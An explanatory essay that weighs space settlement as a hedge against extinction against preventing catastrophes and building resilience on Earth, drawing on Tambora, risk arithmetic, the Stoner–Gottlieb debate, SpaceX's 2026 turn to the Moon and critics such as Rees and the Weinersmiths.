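# Space settlement and prevention as protections against global catastrophe

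## What is being compared: settling space, preventing catastrophes and surviving them on Earth

Space settlement means founding communities that live permanently off Earth, whether in orbit, on the Moon, on Mars or farther out. One of the most common arguments for it is survival. As long as all human beings live on one planet, a large enough disaster could end civilisation or kill everybody, and a second population elsewhere might survive. Many critics of this argument think the same money and talent would protect more people if they went into preventing disasters, for instance by deflecting asteroids, or into food reserves, shelters and planning that would help people survive them on Earth.

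The eruption of Mount Tambora, on the Indonesian island of Sumbawa, shows how these approaches differ. In April 1815, the largest eruption in recorded history threw sulfur gas into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, where it formed fine droplets that reflect sunlight. The droplets blocked part of the Sun's light for three or four years and lowered the planet's average temperature by an estimated 0.4 to 0.7 °C, according to *Healthcare Settings and Infection Prevention*, a paper on the 1817 typhus epidemic in Tuscany. Land cooled more, by 1.9 °C worldwide in 1816, Europe's "year without a summer", according to Wilson, Valler and colleagues (2023) in *Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands*. The cold and wet contributed to famines in parts of Europe, India and China. Hungry people rioted or demonstrated in Great Britain, Ireland and Newfoundland, and in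 Ireland people also died of famine and the diseases that came with it.

*Prevention at source* means stopping the hazardous event itself, or making it smaller, before it does harm. In 1815 that would have meant keeping Tambora's magma in the ground or letting it out gently, which would have averted the famine that followed. Nobody can do this even today, and Wilson and colleagues regard prevention of large eruptions as improbable for now. But the Cambridge risk researcher Lara Mani says in *Risk of volcano catastrophe 'a roll of the dice,' say experts* (2022) that deflecting an asteroid also seemed inconceivable not long ago, and she wants research on manipulating the magma under active volcanoes.

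*Resilience* is the ability of people on Earth to survive a catastrophe and recover from it. It would not prevent a volcanic eruption, but it would reduce the hunger that followed. After Tambora, trade provided some of this resilience. Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide?*, credit imports from Russia with averting famine in Europe. Given the deaths in Ireland, that can only be partly right, but food did move to places that lacked it. A modern response could add rationing, stockpiles and foods that need little sun or warmth, such as seaweed or protein from microbes that feed on methane. Most of this has to be prepared beforehand. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* found that New Zealand's frost-resistant crops, at current production levels, could not feed all its citizens after a nuclear war, even though New Zealand is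 one of the places that researchers most often name as a likely survivor. A narrower kind of resilience is the *refuge*, a place that people prepare so that some of them can survive a catastrophe and rebuild.

A *settlement* is a community living permanently off Earth, whether or not it depends on supplies from Earth. The 1815 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia would not have directly affected settlers on Mars, because they would have lived in pressurised rooms and grown crops under lamps or under sunlight that the volcanic haze did not dim. But they could not have helped the people starving in Ireland after the eruption.

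A measure that limits the loss if a catastrophe happens, without making the catastrophe less likely, is a *hedge*. By that definition a grain store is as much a hedge as a town on Mars. What separates them is the loss they limit, and a small piece of arithmetic makes this plain. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, split the road to extinction into three steps and write the probability of reaching the end as

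p = c × g × e

where c is the probability that a given hazard causes a catastrophe at all, g the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e the probability that a global catastrophe goes on to kill everyone. They call the matching defences prevention, response and resilience, and they put settlements on other planets under resilience, which makes their use of the word wider than the one above. Halving any of the three factors halves p.

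But the three halvings do not protect the people alive at the time equally well. With invented figures for a hazard over a century of c = 2%, g = 50% and e = 10%, the chance of a global catastrophe is 1% and the chance of extinction is 0.1%. Deflection or another form of prevention that halves c lowers these to 0.5% and 0.05%. A settlement that halves e also lowers the chance of extinction to 0.05%, but leaves the chance of a global catastrophe at 1%. Food reserves fall in between, because they can keep a local disaster from becoming global and can keep some people alive if it does.

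### Global catastrophe, collapse and extinction

A *global catastrophe* is an event that kills a large share of people worldwide or disrupts life on most of the planet. The exact threshold is a matter of convention. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who edited an early collection on the subject, set it at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, according to Baum's (2009) review of the book. Jehn and colleagues use a threshold that is now more common, the death of at least a tenth of the world's population within months to years, or about 800 million people today. *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2022) uses an estimate of 12.7 million COVID-19 deaths by January 2022, which is above the first threshold but far below the second.

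*Civilisational collapse* is the loss of large-scale industry, government and knowledge, with survivors who may or may not rebuild. *Extinction* is the death of every human being. *Existential risk* is the risk of extinction or of another permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects. This includes a collapse that lasts forever, but not one that takes five centuries to repair.

Writers on the subject often conflate these outcomes. This distorts the comparison with settlement, partly because the same kind of hazard can produce any of them, depending on its size, and smaller events are more common. Baum points out that an asteroid that could bring down civilisation is presumably smaller than one that could kill everyone, and so arrives more often. A low estimate of extinction risk therefore doesn't show that the risk of collapse is low. For volcanic eruptions, *Radiative forcing by super-volcano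 eruptions* (2024) gives evidence that peak cooling approaches a limit as eruptions grow, based on climate simulations that run up to the largest eruptions known.

The outcomes also call for different kinds of help. If a tenth of humanity is dying, billions of others need food, medicine and working ports, and a town on Mars can supply none of these. If everyone on Earth is dead, the town's residents are the only people left. Collapse falls between these cases and is harder to judge, because survivors on Earth might rebuild without outside help, while the settlement might fail without spare parts that Earth no longer makes.

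Then there is the matter of how bad each outcome is. Baum expresses this as a ratio, the moral weight w of a catastrophe:

w = (expected loss of future wellbeing from the catastrophe) ÷ (expected loss from extinction)

Extinction has a weight of 1 by definition. The weight of a collapse depends on how likely the survivors are to recover and how far into the future one counts. Someone who cares only about the near future will give a catastrophe that kills half of humanity a weight of about 0.5. Someone who counts all future generations and trusts survivors to rebuild will give it a weight close to zero, because humanity would still have its long future. Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord have both argued that recovery is very likely in most cases. Baum, in earlier work with colleagues, was less optimistic. Little research exists that could resolve the question. A low weight for collapse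 makes extinction nearly the only catastrophe worth protecting against, which favours space settlement. A high weight adds a larger class of more frequent disasters, and defences on Earth have more to offer against most of them.

### Natural and human-made risk

*Natural risk* comes from events people do not cause, and *human-made risk* from human activity, such as nuclear war, engineered pathogens or artificial intelligence. Five natural hazards matter most for the argument over settlement. The table describes their effects, based on Baum, Jehn and colleagues, and a review of the field by ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*.

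| Natural hazard | How it does harm |
|---|---|
| Asteroid and comet impacts | Blast, fires and, at sea, tsunamis; then dust and soot that block sunlight, so that the land cools and harvests fail |
| Large volcanic eruptions | Ash and hot flows near the volcano; sulfur droplets in the stratosphere that reflect sunlight, cut rainfall and ruin harvests far away |
| Natural pandemics | Illness and death, and, if enough people stop working, the breakdown of food supply, power and medical care |
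| Nearby stellar explosions | Radiation that strips away much of the ozone layer and exposes life to the Sun's ultraviolet light |
| The brightening Sun | Slow warming, over a billion years or more, until Earth is too hot to live on |

Impacts and eruptions can both cause famine by blocking sunlight, as Tambora did, and soot from cities burning after a nuclear war could do the same. Jehn and colleagues group all three as "abrupt sunlight reduction scenarios". Prevention tends to be specific to one hazard, so a spacecraft that can deflect an asteroid can't stop an eruption or a war. But a country that has learned to feed itself with little sunlight has protected itself against the famine that any of the three could cause.

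Catastrophes are classed as natural or human-made by where the hazard begins, but the harm can depend on both nature and people. For most of human history, a strong solar storm would have done people almost no harm, but now one can knock out power networks. Viruses jump from animals to humans both in nature and in factory farms, and aircraft then spread them. Baum counts seven incidents between 1990 and 2018 in which a small object from space exploded or struck and some military force reacted, and suggests that a government might one day mistake such an explosion for a nuclear attack, which could start a nuclear war. Baum thinks there is a case for abandoning the distinction between natural and human-made catastrophes.

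The distinction between natural and human-made catastrophes remains useful here because the two are prevented differently. To prevent a human-made catastrophe, people have to change what they or their governments do. To prevent a natural one, they have to find the hazard early and then stop it, and nobody has the means to do this for some hazards on the list. The distinction also matters for settlement, because settlers leave Earth's volcanoes behind but bring their weapons, software and conflicts with them.

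### Supplied and self-sufficient settlements

The closest thing to a space settlement so far is the International Space Station, which crews had occupied continuously for 25 years by November 2025. It depends on rockets from Earth for food, spare parts and replacement crews, and could not keep operating without them. The physicist Slava Turyshev of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory observes that a station of this kind can do good science without being a refuge from collapse on Earth. A *self-sufficient settlement* is one that can sustain its people, equipment and population indefinitely without deliveries from Earth, though it may still trade with Earth.

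Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, puts the difference in terms of stocks. For each essential material, the amount in store changes according to

change in stock = local production + imports − losses − material tied up in growth

When Earth can no longer send supplies, imports drop to zero. If local production covers the last two terms, the stock does not shrink. If it does not, the number of years the settlement can survive equals its usable reserve divided by the yearly shortfall. On Turyshev's figures, 1,000 residents eat about 226 tonnes of dry food a year. If they grow half of it and keep 112 tonnes in store, which is six months' full supply, they can last about a year. A larger reserve would let them last longer but would not remove the shortfall. Whichever essential runs out first sets the limit, so ample food does not help if the oxygen plant needs a valve from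 Earth.

According to Turyshev, an existing settlement reduces the chance of losing all of humanity by Pr(E) × q, where E is the irreversible loss of Earth's population and q is the probability that the people elsewhere carry on after it. For a settlement that depends on imports, q is close to zero. Such a settlement can outlast a short interruption, but if deliveries resume, people on Earth have survived anyway, and humanity's survival never depended on the people in space. One exception is that settlers with their own ships might return to an empty but habitable Earth before their supplies ran out. Otherwise, only a self-sufficient settlement can keep humanity alive after the loss of Earth's population. It does not need to be big enough to take in refugees, because its purpose is to keep some people alive, and evacuating Earth would be a far larger undertaking.

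### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement is about facts. If natural catastrophes hardly ever kill everyone, a hedge against natural extinction adds little protection, and the case for settlement has to rest on human-made dangers or the very distant future. If people can learn to deflect asteroids, calm volcanoes or even remake other planets, the case for prevention is stronger, though remaking planets would help settlers as well. The case for settlement also depends on whether a settlement could survive without Earth and how long it would take to reach that point, because a refuge that is unfinished when the catastrophe comes saves nobody. The settlement also has to escape *common-cause risk*, the risk that a single event or process, such as a war that spread to Mars, destroys several worlds or refuges together. The remaining dispute is about values, and better data will not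 end it. People disagree about how much weight to give the lives that prevention and food reserves could save this century, compared with a small change in the odds that there will be any people in the centuries after.

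## The case for settling space as a hedge

People have argued for decades that settlements in space would protect humanity from disaster, but the disaster they had in mind has changed. In 1980 Louis Halle, a former US State Department official, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that space colonies would allow humanity to outlive a nuclear war. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), the astronomer Carl Sagan was concerned with asteroids and comets. He argued that because impacts threaten every planet in the long run, "every surviving civilization is obliged to become spacefaring". He nevertheless advised only visiting other worlds for the time being, and settling them later.

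The physicist Stephen Hawking worried about several dangers, including nuclear war and engineered viruses. In January 2016, around the time of his BBC Reith Lectures, he said that the chance of a disaster in any one year might be quite low, but that it adds up to near certainty over the next thousand or ten thousand years. He said that people should have spread into space by then, but he thought that self-sustaining colonies were at least a century away and that people would have to be very careful in the meantime.

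Elon Musk, the founder of the rocket company SpaceX, argued in 2017 that some extinction event will eventually come if people stay on Earth forever, and that the alternative is to live on more than one planet. He did not name a particular disaster. His article, "Making Humans a Multi-Planetary Species", appeared in the journal *New Space* and grew out of a talk he gave to a space congress in Mexico the year before. He estimated that a self-sustaining city on Mars would need about a million people, which means 10,000 flights at 100 passengers a ship, and would take 40 to 100 years from the first flight. The price of a seat would have to fall to about $200,000, roughly the price of a typical American house at the time.

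The best-known version of the argument is a joke that the dinosaurs died out because they had no space programme. The philosopher Joseph Gottlieb, in *Space Colonization and Existential Risk*, traces it to the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, by way of another, Larry Niven. Others credit Niven. The joke is a better argument for space programmes than for settlements, since a space programme could also have deflected the asteroid. Clarke imagined that solution in his 1973 novel *Rendezvous with Rama*, where a system called Spaceguard watches for dangerous objects.

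### The premises

Put as a chain of reasoning, the case for settlement has four premises:

1. Everyone lives on one planet, and a single event there could kill them all or end civilisation for good.
2. People will not manage to foresee or stop every such event.
3. A self-sufficient population far away would survive many of these events, including some that nobody has thought of.
4. People may not always have the wealth, technology and political will to build such a settlement.

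If all four hold, people should start building soon, before they know which disaster they are guarding against.

Critics question how often an event big enough to kill everyone on one planet occurs, but seldom deny that one could. The astronomer Milan Ćirković (2022) answers in *The nutshell kings* that people already own weapons capable of destroying their planetary habitat, and that this threat will remain as long as they have only one. He also compares today's sceptics to someone advising early humans never to leave the Olduvai Gorge in Tanzania, and writes that it is an open question whether the species would still exist had they listened. The comparison understates the difficulty of settling Mars, because migrants out of East Africa found air, water and food along the way, and a small band could set off with few resources.

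The claim that people do not know all the dangers they face has good historical support. The United States and the Soviet Union had been building nuclear arsenals for more than thirty years before scientists worked out, in the early 1980s, that soot from a nuclear war could cause a worldwide famine. Halle's article came out shortly before that work. People have to identify a hazard before they can prevent it, whereas a settlement on Mars would protect its residents by being far away. But distance helps only against dangers that stay on Earth, and nobody knows what share of the unidentified ones would. Settling space is also not the only measure that can protect against unidentified dangers, since food reserves help in a famine whatever its cause.

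The history of lunar flight supports the worry that the opportunity may pass. Gottlieb cites President Nixon's cancellation of the Apollo programme as an example of how one government drops the commitments of another. After December 1972 nobody travelled to the Moon until April 2026, when four astronauts flew around it without landing. The United States had the money to return throughout those 53 years but lacked the will. Yet this history also counts against relying on a settlement, because the same loss of interest could come while the settlement is half built and still needs deliveries.

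### The arithmetic of two worlds

Suppose that each century a world has a probability p of losing its whole population. With people on one world, the chance that humanity dies out in a given century is p. With self-sufficient populations on two worlds, and dangers that strike each independently of the other, the chance of losing both is

p × p = p²

If p is 1%, a second independent world lowers the chance of losing every world from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, and a third lowers it to 1 in a million. The hedge is appealing because each new world divides the remaining risk by a hundred, without anyone having to make any of the worlds safer.

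Over longer periods, the result depends on whether survivors resettle a world that has lost its people. With p still at 1% a century, the table shows the chance that humanity has died out by the end of each period. The last row assumes that survivors resettle any such world before the next century begins.

| | 1 century | 10 centuries | 100 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One world | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
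| Two worlds, no resettlement | 0.01% | 0.9% | 40% |
| Two worlds, with resettlement | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

The first row supports Hawking's point that small risks add up. The second shows that two worlds that never help each other only delay extinction, since the chance of it is still 40% after ten thousand years. Most of the long-run protection comes from resettlement, so the people on Mars would need enough ships and industry to repopulate Earth, and Earth would have to still be habitable.

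A second world cannot remove more risk than there was to begin with. At p = 1%, it removes 0.99 percentage points of risk a century, but if p were one in a million, it could remove at most one in a million, even though it would cut the risk by a larger factor. The 1% figure is only an example, and natural hazards alone may justify a much smaller one. The calculation also assumes that the two losses are independent, and any danger that can reach both worlds adds its own probability to p².

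The formula also assumes that both worlds are equally likely to fail, which is optimistic for a young settlement that depends on machines for its air. If Mars had a 50% chance of failing in any century, the chance of losing both worlds in the first century would be 1% × 50%, or 0.5%, which is half the risk with Earth alone rather than a hundredth of it.

### Does survival come first?

Some philosophers have asked what could justify the costs of settling space, even if it works as a hedge. Brian Patrick Green, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, makes a case for it in a 2019 article in the journal *Futures*, "Self-preservation should be humankind's first ethical priority and therefore rapid space settlement is ...". He argues that survival comes before other goals because it makes them possible. If there are no people, nobody can pursue justice, knowledge or anything else that people value.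 But putting survival first does not settle whether space settlement, asteroid surveys or grain stores would do most to protect it.

Gottlieb asks a narrower question, whether settling Mars is permissible. He was replying to the philosopher Ian Stoner, who argued in 2017 that people ought not to settle it. Stoner's "principle of scientific conservation" permits destructive or seriously invasive study of an object of scientific interest only if the study does not threaten what makes the object valuable and no gentler method would be adequate. He argues that settling Mars would violate this principle. Strong enough reasons could override it, but Stoner considers five possible reasons, including the survival of humanity, and finds none sufficient.

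Stoner objects that a Mars colony would protect against few threats to human survival. It would not escape a nearby supernova or an early expansion of the Sun, and settlers would take war and environmental destruction with them. The remaining threats are disasters such as a large impact on Earth, which Stoner thinks people could survive anyway. Stoner writes that the asteroid that struck Chicxulub in Mexico 66 million years ago killed the dinosaurs "because they lacked blankets". He would rather invest in finding and deflecting asteroids, in seed banks and in better ways of preserving knowledge.

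Gottlieb answers with a thought experiment in which archaeologists find a new pyramid at Giza containing an elixir that offers the best chance of curing cancer. They can reach the elixir only by destroying the pyramid and everything else in it. Gottlieb expects most readers to agree that destroying it is permissible. If saving many lives outweighs the scientific value of a pyramid, then improving humanity's chance of survival should outweigh the scientific value of an untouched Mars.

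Gottlieb varies the story to address objections. In one version, the pyramid holds only an essential ingredient of the cure. This stands for the possibility that Mars is a poor refuge but a useful stop on the way to a better one, perhaps as a depot where ships take on fuel made from Martian ice. In another, the archaeologists have only a 30% chance of getting the elixir, which stands for what Gottlieb calls a conservative estimate of a Mars colony's chance of success. He thinks the archaeologists should still go ahead.

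He also answers Stoner's points about particular threats. A nuclear war could happen on Mars, but a war on Earth need not spread there. For the dinosaurs, the realistic alternative to a space programme would have been a huge system of bunkers with provisions for thousands of years, because blankets would not have been enough. Asteroid detection protects only against asteroids, whereas a distant colony could also escape a pandemic.

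The pyramid story shows that other considerations can outweigh scientific value. It is a weaker guide to whether a Mars colony is worth its cost, because the two 30% chances are of different things. If the archaeologists succeed, the cure immediately starts saving lives from a disease that kills about ten million people a year, whereas a successful colony saves humanity only if everyone on Earth dies. With the 1% risk of extinction per century used above, a colony with a 30% chance of working lowers that risk to about 0.7%. That reduction could still be worth a great deal to someone who counts all future generations. Gottlieb does not derive the 30% from any engineering or population study.

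Gottlieb is careful to separate permission from duty. To show that people *must* settle Mars, he says, one would have to defend three further claims:

- people have an obligation to ensure humanity's long-term survival;
- that obligation requires them to take whichever feasible actions make survival most likely;
- settling Mars is one of those actions.

The last is a factual claim, and Gottlieb acknowledges that it needs a fuller defence than he gives. Ideally, someone would compare the costs and benefits of a Mars colony with those of other measures, such as cutting nuclear arsenals and limiting climate change. Gottlieb (2023) takes no side in his later chapter, *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, which sets out a framework for weighing the protection that settlement might offer against warnings that it could cause suffering on an enormous scale.

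The 2019 article compares starting a settlement early to buying health insurance before falling ill. A colony begun only after astronomers had found a planet-killing asteroid might not be ready in time. That is a sound reason to start early if a colony is going to be built at all. Unlike health insurance, though, a Mars colony would not protect most of the people who paid for it.

### SpaceX turns from Mars to the Moon

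SpaceX is the company most closely associated with the hedge argument, and for most of its history it favoured Mars as the site for a settlement. In January 2025 Musk called the Moon "a distraction", but on 8 February 2026 he announced that SpaceX had shifted its focus to building a "self-growing city" there. He expected the Moon city to take less than 10 years and one on Mars more than 20.

*A city on the moon* (Wall, 2026) quotes posts that attribute the difference mainly to launch intervals. Ships can leave for Mars only when the planets line up, every 26 months, and the trip takes six months. They can leave for the Moon every ten days and arrive two days later. That allows about 365 departures for the Moon in ten years, but only about nine for Mars in twenty. Builders of a Moon city could therefore find what had broken, change the design and send a replacement within weeks.

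A day later Musk gave another reason, which he said mattered most. He worried that "a natural or manmade catastrophe stops the resupply ships coming from Earth", and that the colony would then die out. He still wanted to start building a city on Mars in about five to seven years, but the Moon would provide a foothold sooner, according to posts reproduced in SpacePolicyOnline's *Musk Embraces the Moon* (2026).

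Musk is conceding that settlers would depend on Earth for years on the Moon and decades on Mars, and that during that time the catastrophe the settlement is meant to outlast would kill them too. Counting from February 2026, his estimates imply that this dependence could last until 2036 on the Moon and would last until at least 2046 on Mars.

Those dates may also be for something less than self-sufficiency. A "self-growing" city might make its own walls, oxygen and solar panels but still import computer chips and medicines. In 2017, Musk estimated that a fully self-sustaining city on Mars would take 40 to 100 years. In SpacePolicyOnline's view, a city on either world that could exist without supplies from Earth "remains the realm of science fiction".

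Settlers would also find it harder to live on local resources on the Moon than on Mars. Gottlieb preferred Mars because it has a day of about 24 hours, a thin atmosphere that settlers could compress for use indoors, and plenty of water ice. Musk noted that fuel is relatively scarce on the Moon. SpaceX has chosen the Moon despite this because builders can reach it more often.

Survival may not be the only motive. SpaceX had just acquired Musk's artificial-intelligence company, xAI, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. It also held a $2.9 billion NASA contract for a lunar lander that was well behind schedule. Musk described lunar factories that would build satellites for AI computing and send them into deep space with an electromagnetic launcher, though he called this a "bonus element" of the plan. It is unclear how much each consideration mattered. The commercial side matters for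 the hedge because a factory town that makes its money by selling to Earth has good reason to import whatever is cheaper to make there. It could prosper for decades without becoming self-sufficient.

### The lunar and Mars programmes in late 2026

The longest stay on the Moon was about three days, in 1972. The next landing is part of Artemis, the American programme to return astronauts there. NASA flew the Artemis II crew around the Moon in April 2026. SpaceX and Jeff Bezos's Blue Origin are each building a lander. NASA plans to test one or both in Earth orbit in 2027, during Artemis III, and to land astronauts in 2028 on Artemis IV. It will not choose between the landers until tests show that one is clearly better, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026). Each company must first land on the Moon without a crew, Spaceflight Now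 (2026) reported in May.

SpaceX's lander is a version of Starship, the very large reusable rocket that would also carry settlers and cargo. Starship first reached orbit on 28 September 2026 and released a batch of communications satellites, but SpaceX cut the flight short for safety (Scripps News, *SpaceX's supersized Starship launches into orbit for the first time*, 2026). To go farther, a Starship must refuel from other Starships in space. Wall estimated that each lunar mission would need 10 or 12 tanker flights. By November the number was still unknown, and the plan called for refuelling in two separate orbits (Dinner, *Do we know how many Starship launches SpaceX will need*, 2026).

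NASA also wants a lunar base. It has awarded about $600 million for four robotic landings in late 2028, and Aerospace America reports that the agency aims to have the base's first elements in place by 2030. *NASA's Human Landing System*, a set of slides by lander programme manager Steve Creech, gives a delivery date for the astronauts' habitat of no earlier than fiscal year 2033, which begins in October 2032. If Musk's ten-year estimate for a lunar city holds, the city would be growing by itself little more than three years after the habitat's earliest delivery date.

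Mars is further off. In 2016 Musk suggested that SpaceX could land there by 2018, and he later moved the date to 2022, according to Scientific American's *Elon Musk says SpaceX will prioritize a city on the moon* (2026). In 2025 the plan was to launch five uncrewed Starships in 2026. In February 2026 Musk still thought that people might fly to Mars in 2031. By December he was hoping for a first landing, uncrewed, in five or six years, according to Kommersant's *Илон Маск надеется на посадку Starship на Марсе через пять-шесть лет* (2026). In 2016 he had suggested it could happen within two years. NASA may move resources from Mars to the Moon, according to Scientific American's *NASA unveils four new robotic missions*, though it still plans to launch three small helicopters to Mars in December 2028, according to slides from the National Academies.

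## The case for preventing catastrophes at source

Some of the firmest opponents of settling Mars as a hedge have spent years worrying about global catastrophe. The cosmologist Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal until 2025, co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. In *The Future of Spaceflight*, a speech from May 2024, he called it "a dangerous delusion to think that space offers an escape from Earth's problems". He said even climate change would be far easier to cope with than terraforming Mars, which means giving it air and a climate like Earth's. He does not want taxpayers to fund astronauts' trips there, because robots can do more and more of the science. He disagrees with Elon Musk about mass emigration, but he would cheer on privately funded adventurers, who he thinks may have a base on Mars by 2100.

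According to *The Mars Delusion* (Wismayer, 2026), the ecologist Kelly Weinersmith and her husband Zach, a cartoonist, were enthusiasts who meant to explain that space settlement was coming soon, but they changed their minds during their research. In *A City on Mars* (Weinersmith and Weinersmith, 2023), they still see "a decent case for a Plan B reserve of humanity off-world", but no good case for hurrying.

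More recent critics are blunter. In 2025, the astrophysicist and journalist Adam Becker published a book attacking technology billionaires' plans for space. *Um, No, We're Not Colonizing Mars*, his summary of the book, calls these plans a dangerous distraction from problems on Earth. *Elon Musk is deluded about life on Mars* (Whitehouse, 2026) reports that part of Musk's share award from SpaceX depends on a colony of a million people on Mars. Whitehouse thinks nobody can meet that condition.

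When these writers discuss solving problems on Earth, they usually mean both prevention and resilience. Four arguments support this approach. Prevention saves the people who would otherwise die, as well as civilisation. It can start now, and its tools are useful even if the catastrophe never comes. Finally, Earth would still be easier to live on than Mars after almost any catastrophe.

### Lives, timing and other uses

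Deflecting an asteroid that would kill a tenth of humanity would save about 800 million people. A town on Mars could not take in that many. Weinersmith and Weinersmith calculate that the world's population was growing by about 80 million a year in 2022, so holding it steady would mean launching 220,000 people a day. At Musk's figure of 100 passengers per ship, that is 2,200 launches a day. Most advocates of settlement as a hedge do not propose an evacuation, but a settlement without one leaves almost everyone alive unprotected. How much weight their protection should have against the survival of civilisation is a moral question.

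The argument from timing is that prevention lowers the risk as soon as it begins to work, while a settlement lowers the risk of extinction only once it is nearly complete. Slate Star Codex's *[ACC] Should We Colonize Space To Mitigate X-Risk?* (2019) favours reserves of humanity off Earth or in closed systems on it, but it also lists the World Health Organization (WHO), climate treaties and asteroid-hunting telescopes as prevention already under way. The WHO intensified its campaign against smallpox in 1967 and declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Smallpox had killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century alone.

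In 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), a collection of interviews from the careers charity's podcast, Zach Weinersmith says that if he had a sum of money to get humanity through the next century, he would spend "probably zero" of it on settling space. He says a settlement that could outlive Earth would need about a million people, and perhaps many times more. The lowest estimate he and his wife found was 100,000, from the engineer Casey Handmer, and it assumed great advances in robotics. Advocates reply that the chance to settle space may not last. The Weinersmiths answer that even if the present age of spaceflight is brief, it is too poor to produce a Mars settlement that can survive without Earth, so rushing would not help.

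The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, asked Weinersmith whether advanced AI might shorten the wait. He agreed that it might, and said he could not predict even five years of AI progress. But machines able to make Mars liveable would also be available on Earth, and he did not think faster progress in space technology would obviously make people safer.

The timing argument for prevention is weaker for some hazards, such as large volcanic eruptions. Nobody can yet stop one, so starting now means starting research. Still, if the Weinersmiths' population figures are right, settlement cannot be the main protection for the next several decades.

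Prevention also has benefits in years without a catastrophe. Laboratories that look for the next pandemic also find ordinary outbreaks, and a telescope built to search for dangerous asteroids adds to knowledge of the solar system. Once smallpox was gone, countries could stop vaccinating against it. Space settlement has by-products too. Systems that recycle air and water for astronauts could help people in dry regions, and a sealed farm designed for Mars could serve as a shelter on Earth. A government that wants better water recycling can fund it directly, without building a Martian town, but it could also fund research on the solar system without an asteroid survey.

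Some tools of prevention could also be used to cause harm. A technology that can deflect an asteroid away from Earth could, in principle, direct one towards it. The argument that prevention has other benefits therefore supports surveys and disease monitoring more clearly than it supports deflection.

### A damaged Earth compared with Mars

Becker points out that mammals survived the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, but no mammal could survive unprotected on Mars today. Weinersmith and Weinersmith write that "Staying alive on Earth requires fire and a pointy stick," while survival in space takes equipment that people can barely manufacture on Earth.

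The Chicxulub impact is a severe test of this claim. It led to the extinction of about 75% of species, according to Purdue University's *Dinosaur-killing asteroid may have helped create a long-lived underground home for life*. The palaeontologist Alessandro Chiarenza and the climatologist Alexander Farnsworth simulated the climate of the time in 14 scenarios, which included the impact, the huge eruptions then under way in India, or both. They dimmed sunlight by 5% to 20%, as National Geographic (2020) reported. In the simulations, the impact left no suitable habitat for dinosaurs anywhere, while the eruptions alone left some, according to Imperial College London's *Asteroid impact, not volcanoes, made the Earth uninhabitable for dinosaurs*.

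The table compares those two Earths with Mars. The figures for Mars are Wismayer's, except for sunlight, which follows from the planet's distance from the Sun. The long volcanic winter would require a series of eruptions, because the droplets from a single eruption fall out of the air within a few years.

| | Mars today | Earth after a Chicxulub-sized impact | Earth in a long volcanic winter |
|---|---|---|---|
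| Air | 95% carbon dioxide; nobody can breathe it | Breathable, but full of dust and soot at first | Breathable, except near the volcanoes |
| Pressure | About 6 millibars, 0.6% of Earth's | Normal | Normal |
| Gravity | 38% of Earth's | Normal | Normal |
| Water | Plentiful underground ice, mainly in the north | Oceans, lakes and ice; less rain | Oceans, lakes and ice; less rain |
| Radiation | About 50 times Earth's average | Air and magnetic field still block most of it; ozone loss could let in more ultraviolet | Much the same, with possible ozone loss |
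| Sunlight | About 43% of Earth's, always | Very little at first, then a gradual recovery | Reduced while eruptions continue |

The damaged Earth would still have far more suitable air, pressure and gravity than Mars. A person could walk outside in a coat and perhaps a dust mask, whereas on Mars they would need a pressure suit, and nobody knows whether children could grow up healthy in Martian gravity. Earth would also get more sunlight most of the time. After a 20% dimming, it would still get nearly twice as much light as Mars gets in clear weather. A Martian greenhouse would have the advantage only in the first dark period after the impact, when dust and soot blocked most of the light on Earth.

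Mars is also colder, at about −60 °C on average, and its soil contains perchlorates, salts that can disrupt the thyroid gland. Do the Math's *Space as a Window* compares space stations with the research base at the South Pole, where nobody has lived permanently. Staff there have air and frozen water around them but import their food and fuel. People on Mars would face similar conditions without breathable air.

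Life returned even to the crater, which held a thriving ecosystem within 30,000 years, according to Brogan's *'Surprisingly fast' recovery of life at dinosaur-killing asteroid impact site*. That is fast for an ecosystem but too slow to feed survivors. Harvests would fail worldwide after such an impact, and most people might starve even though the air would still be breathable.

The comparison shows that Earth would remain the better place to live, but not that anyone would survive there. An epidemic that killed everyone on Earth would leave the air, water and farmland as they were. Distance would protect people on Mars from that kind of danger, regardless of how thin the Martian air is.

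The comparison is also unfair if it sets a finished Martian town against an unprepared Earth. The town would have stores, power and working greenhouses on the day of the impact, but engineers could build the same greenhouses on Earth without the machinery for making air. Zach Weinersmith says that if the aim is only to keep a pocket of people alive, digging a hole or building a city underwater would be much easier. This argument supports refuges on Earth more than prevention at source, since the quality of the air after an impact is no reason to deflect the asteroid.

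The one natural change that would eventually reverse the comparison is the slow brightening of the Sun.

### The Economist and Anders Sandberg

The Economist's leading article *For life, not for an afterlife* (2016), published days after Musk's talk in Mexico that September, praised his vision but attacked his motive. It accepted that Earth will become uninhabitable, but argued that worrying about something a billion years away takes long-term thinking too far. It said that a pandemic or a nuclear war might kill billions, but that extinction "requires getting rid of everyone", which diseases and wars do not do. It called trying to hide from extinction "ignoble" and argued that it is better for the most talented people to share Earth's risks than to have a way of escaping them.

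Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, replied in *The goodness of being multi-planetary* on the university's Practical Ethics blog. Sandberg, who later worked with Cotton-Barratt and Daniel on the three-step model of extinction, partly agreed about natural risks. Mammal species last about a million years on average, and humans are numerous, widespread and adaptable, so he put the natural risk of extinction at not much more than one in a million a year. He worried far more about human-made dangers, because people invent new ones and can aim them at each other. He also thought that even a small chance of extinction deserves attention, because the loss, which includes all future generations, would be so great.

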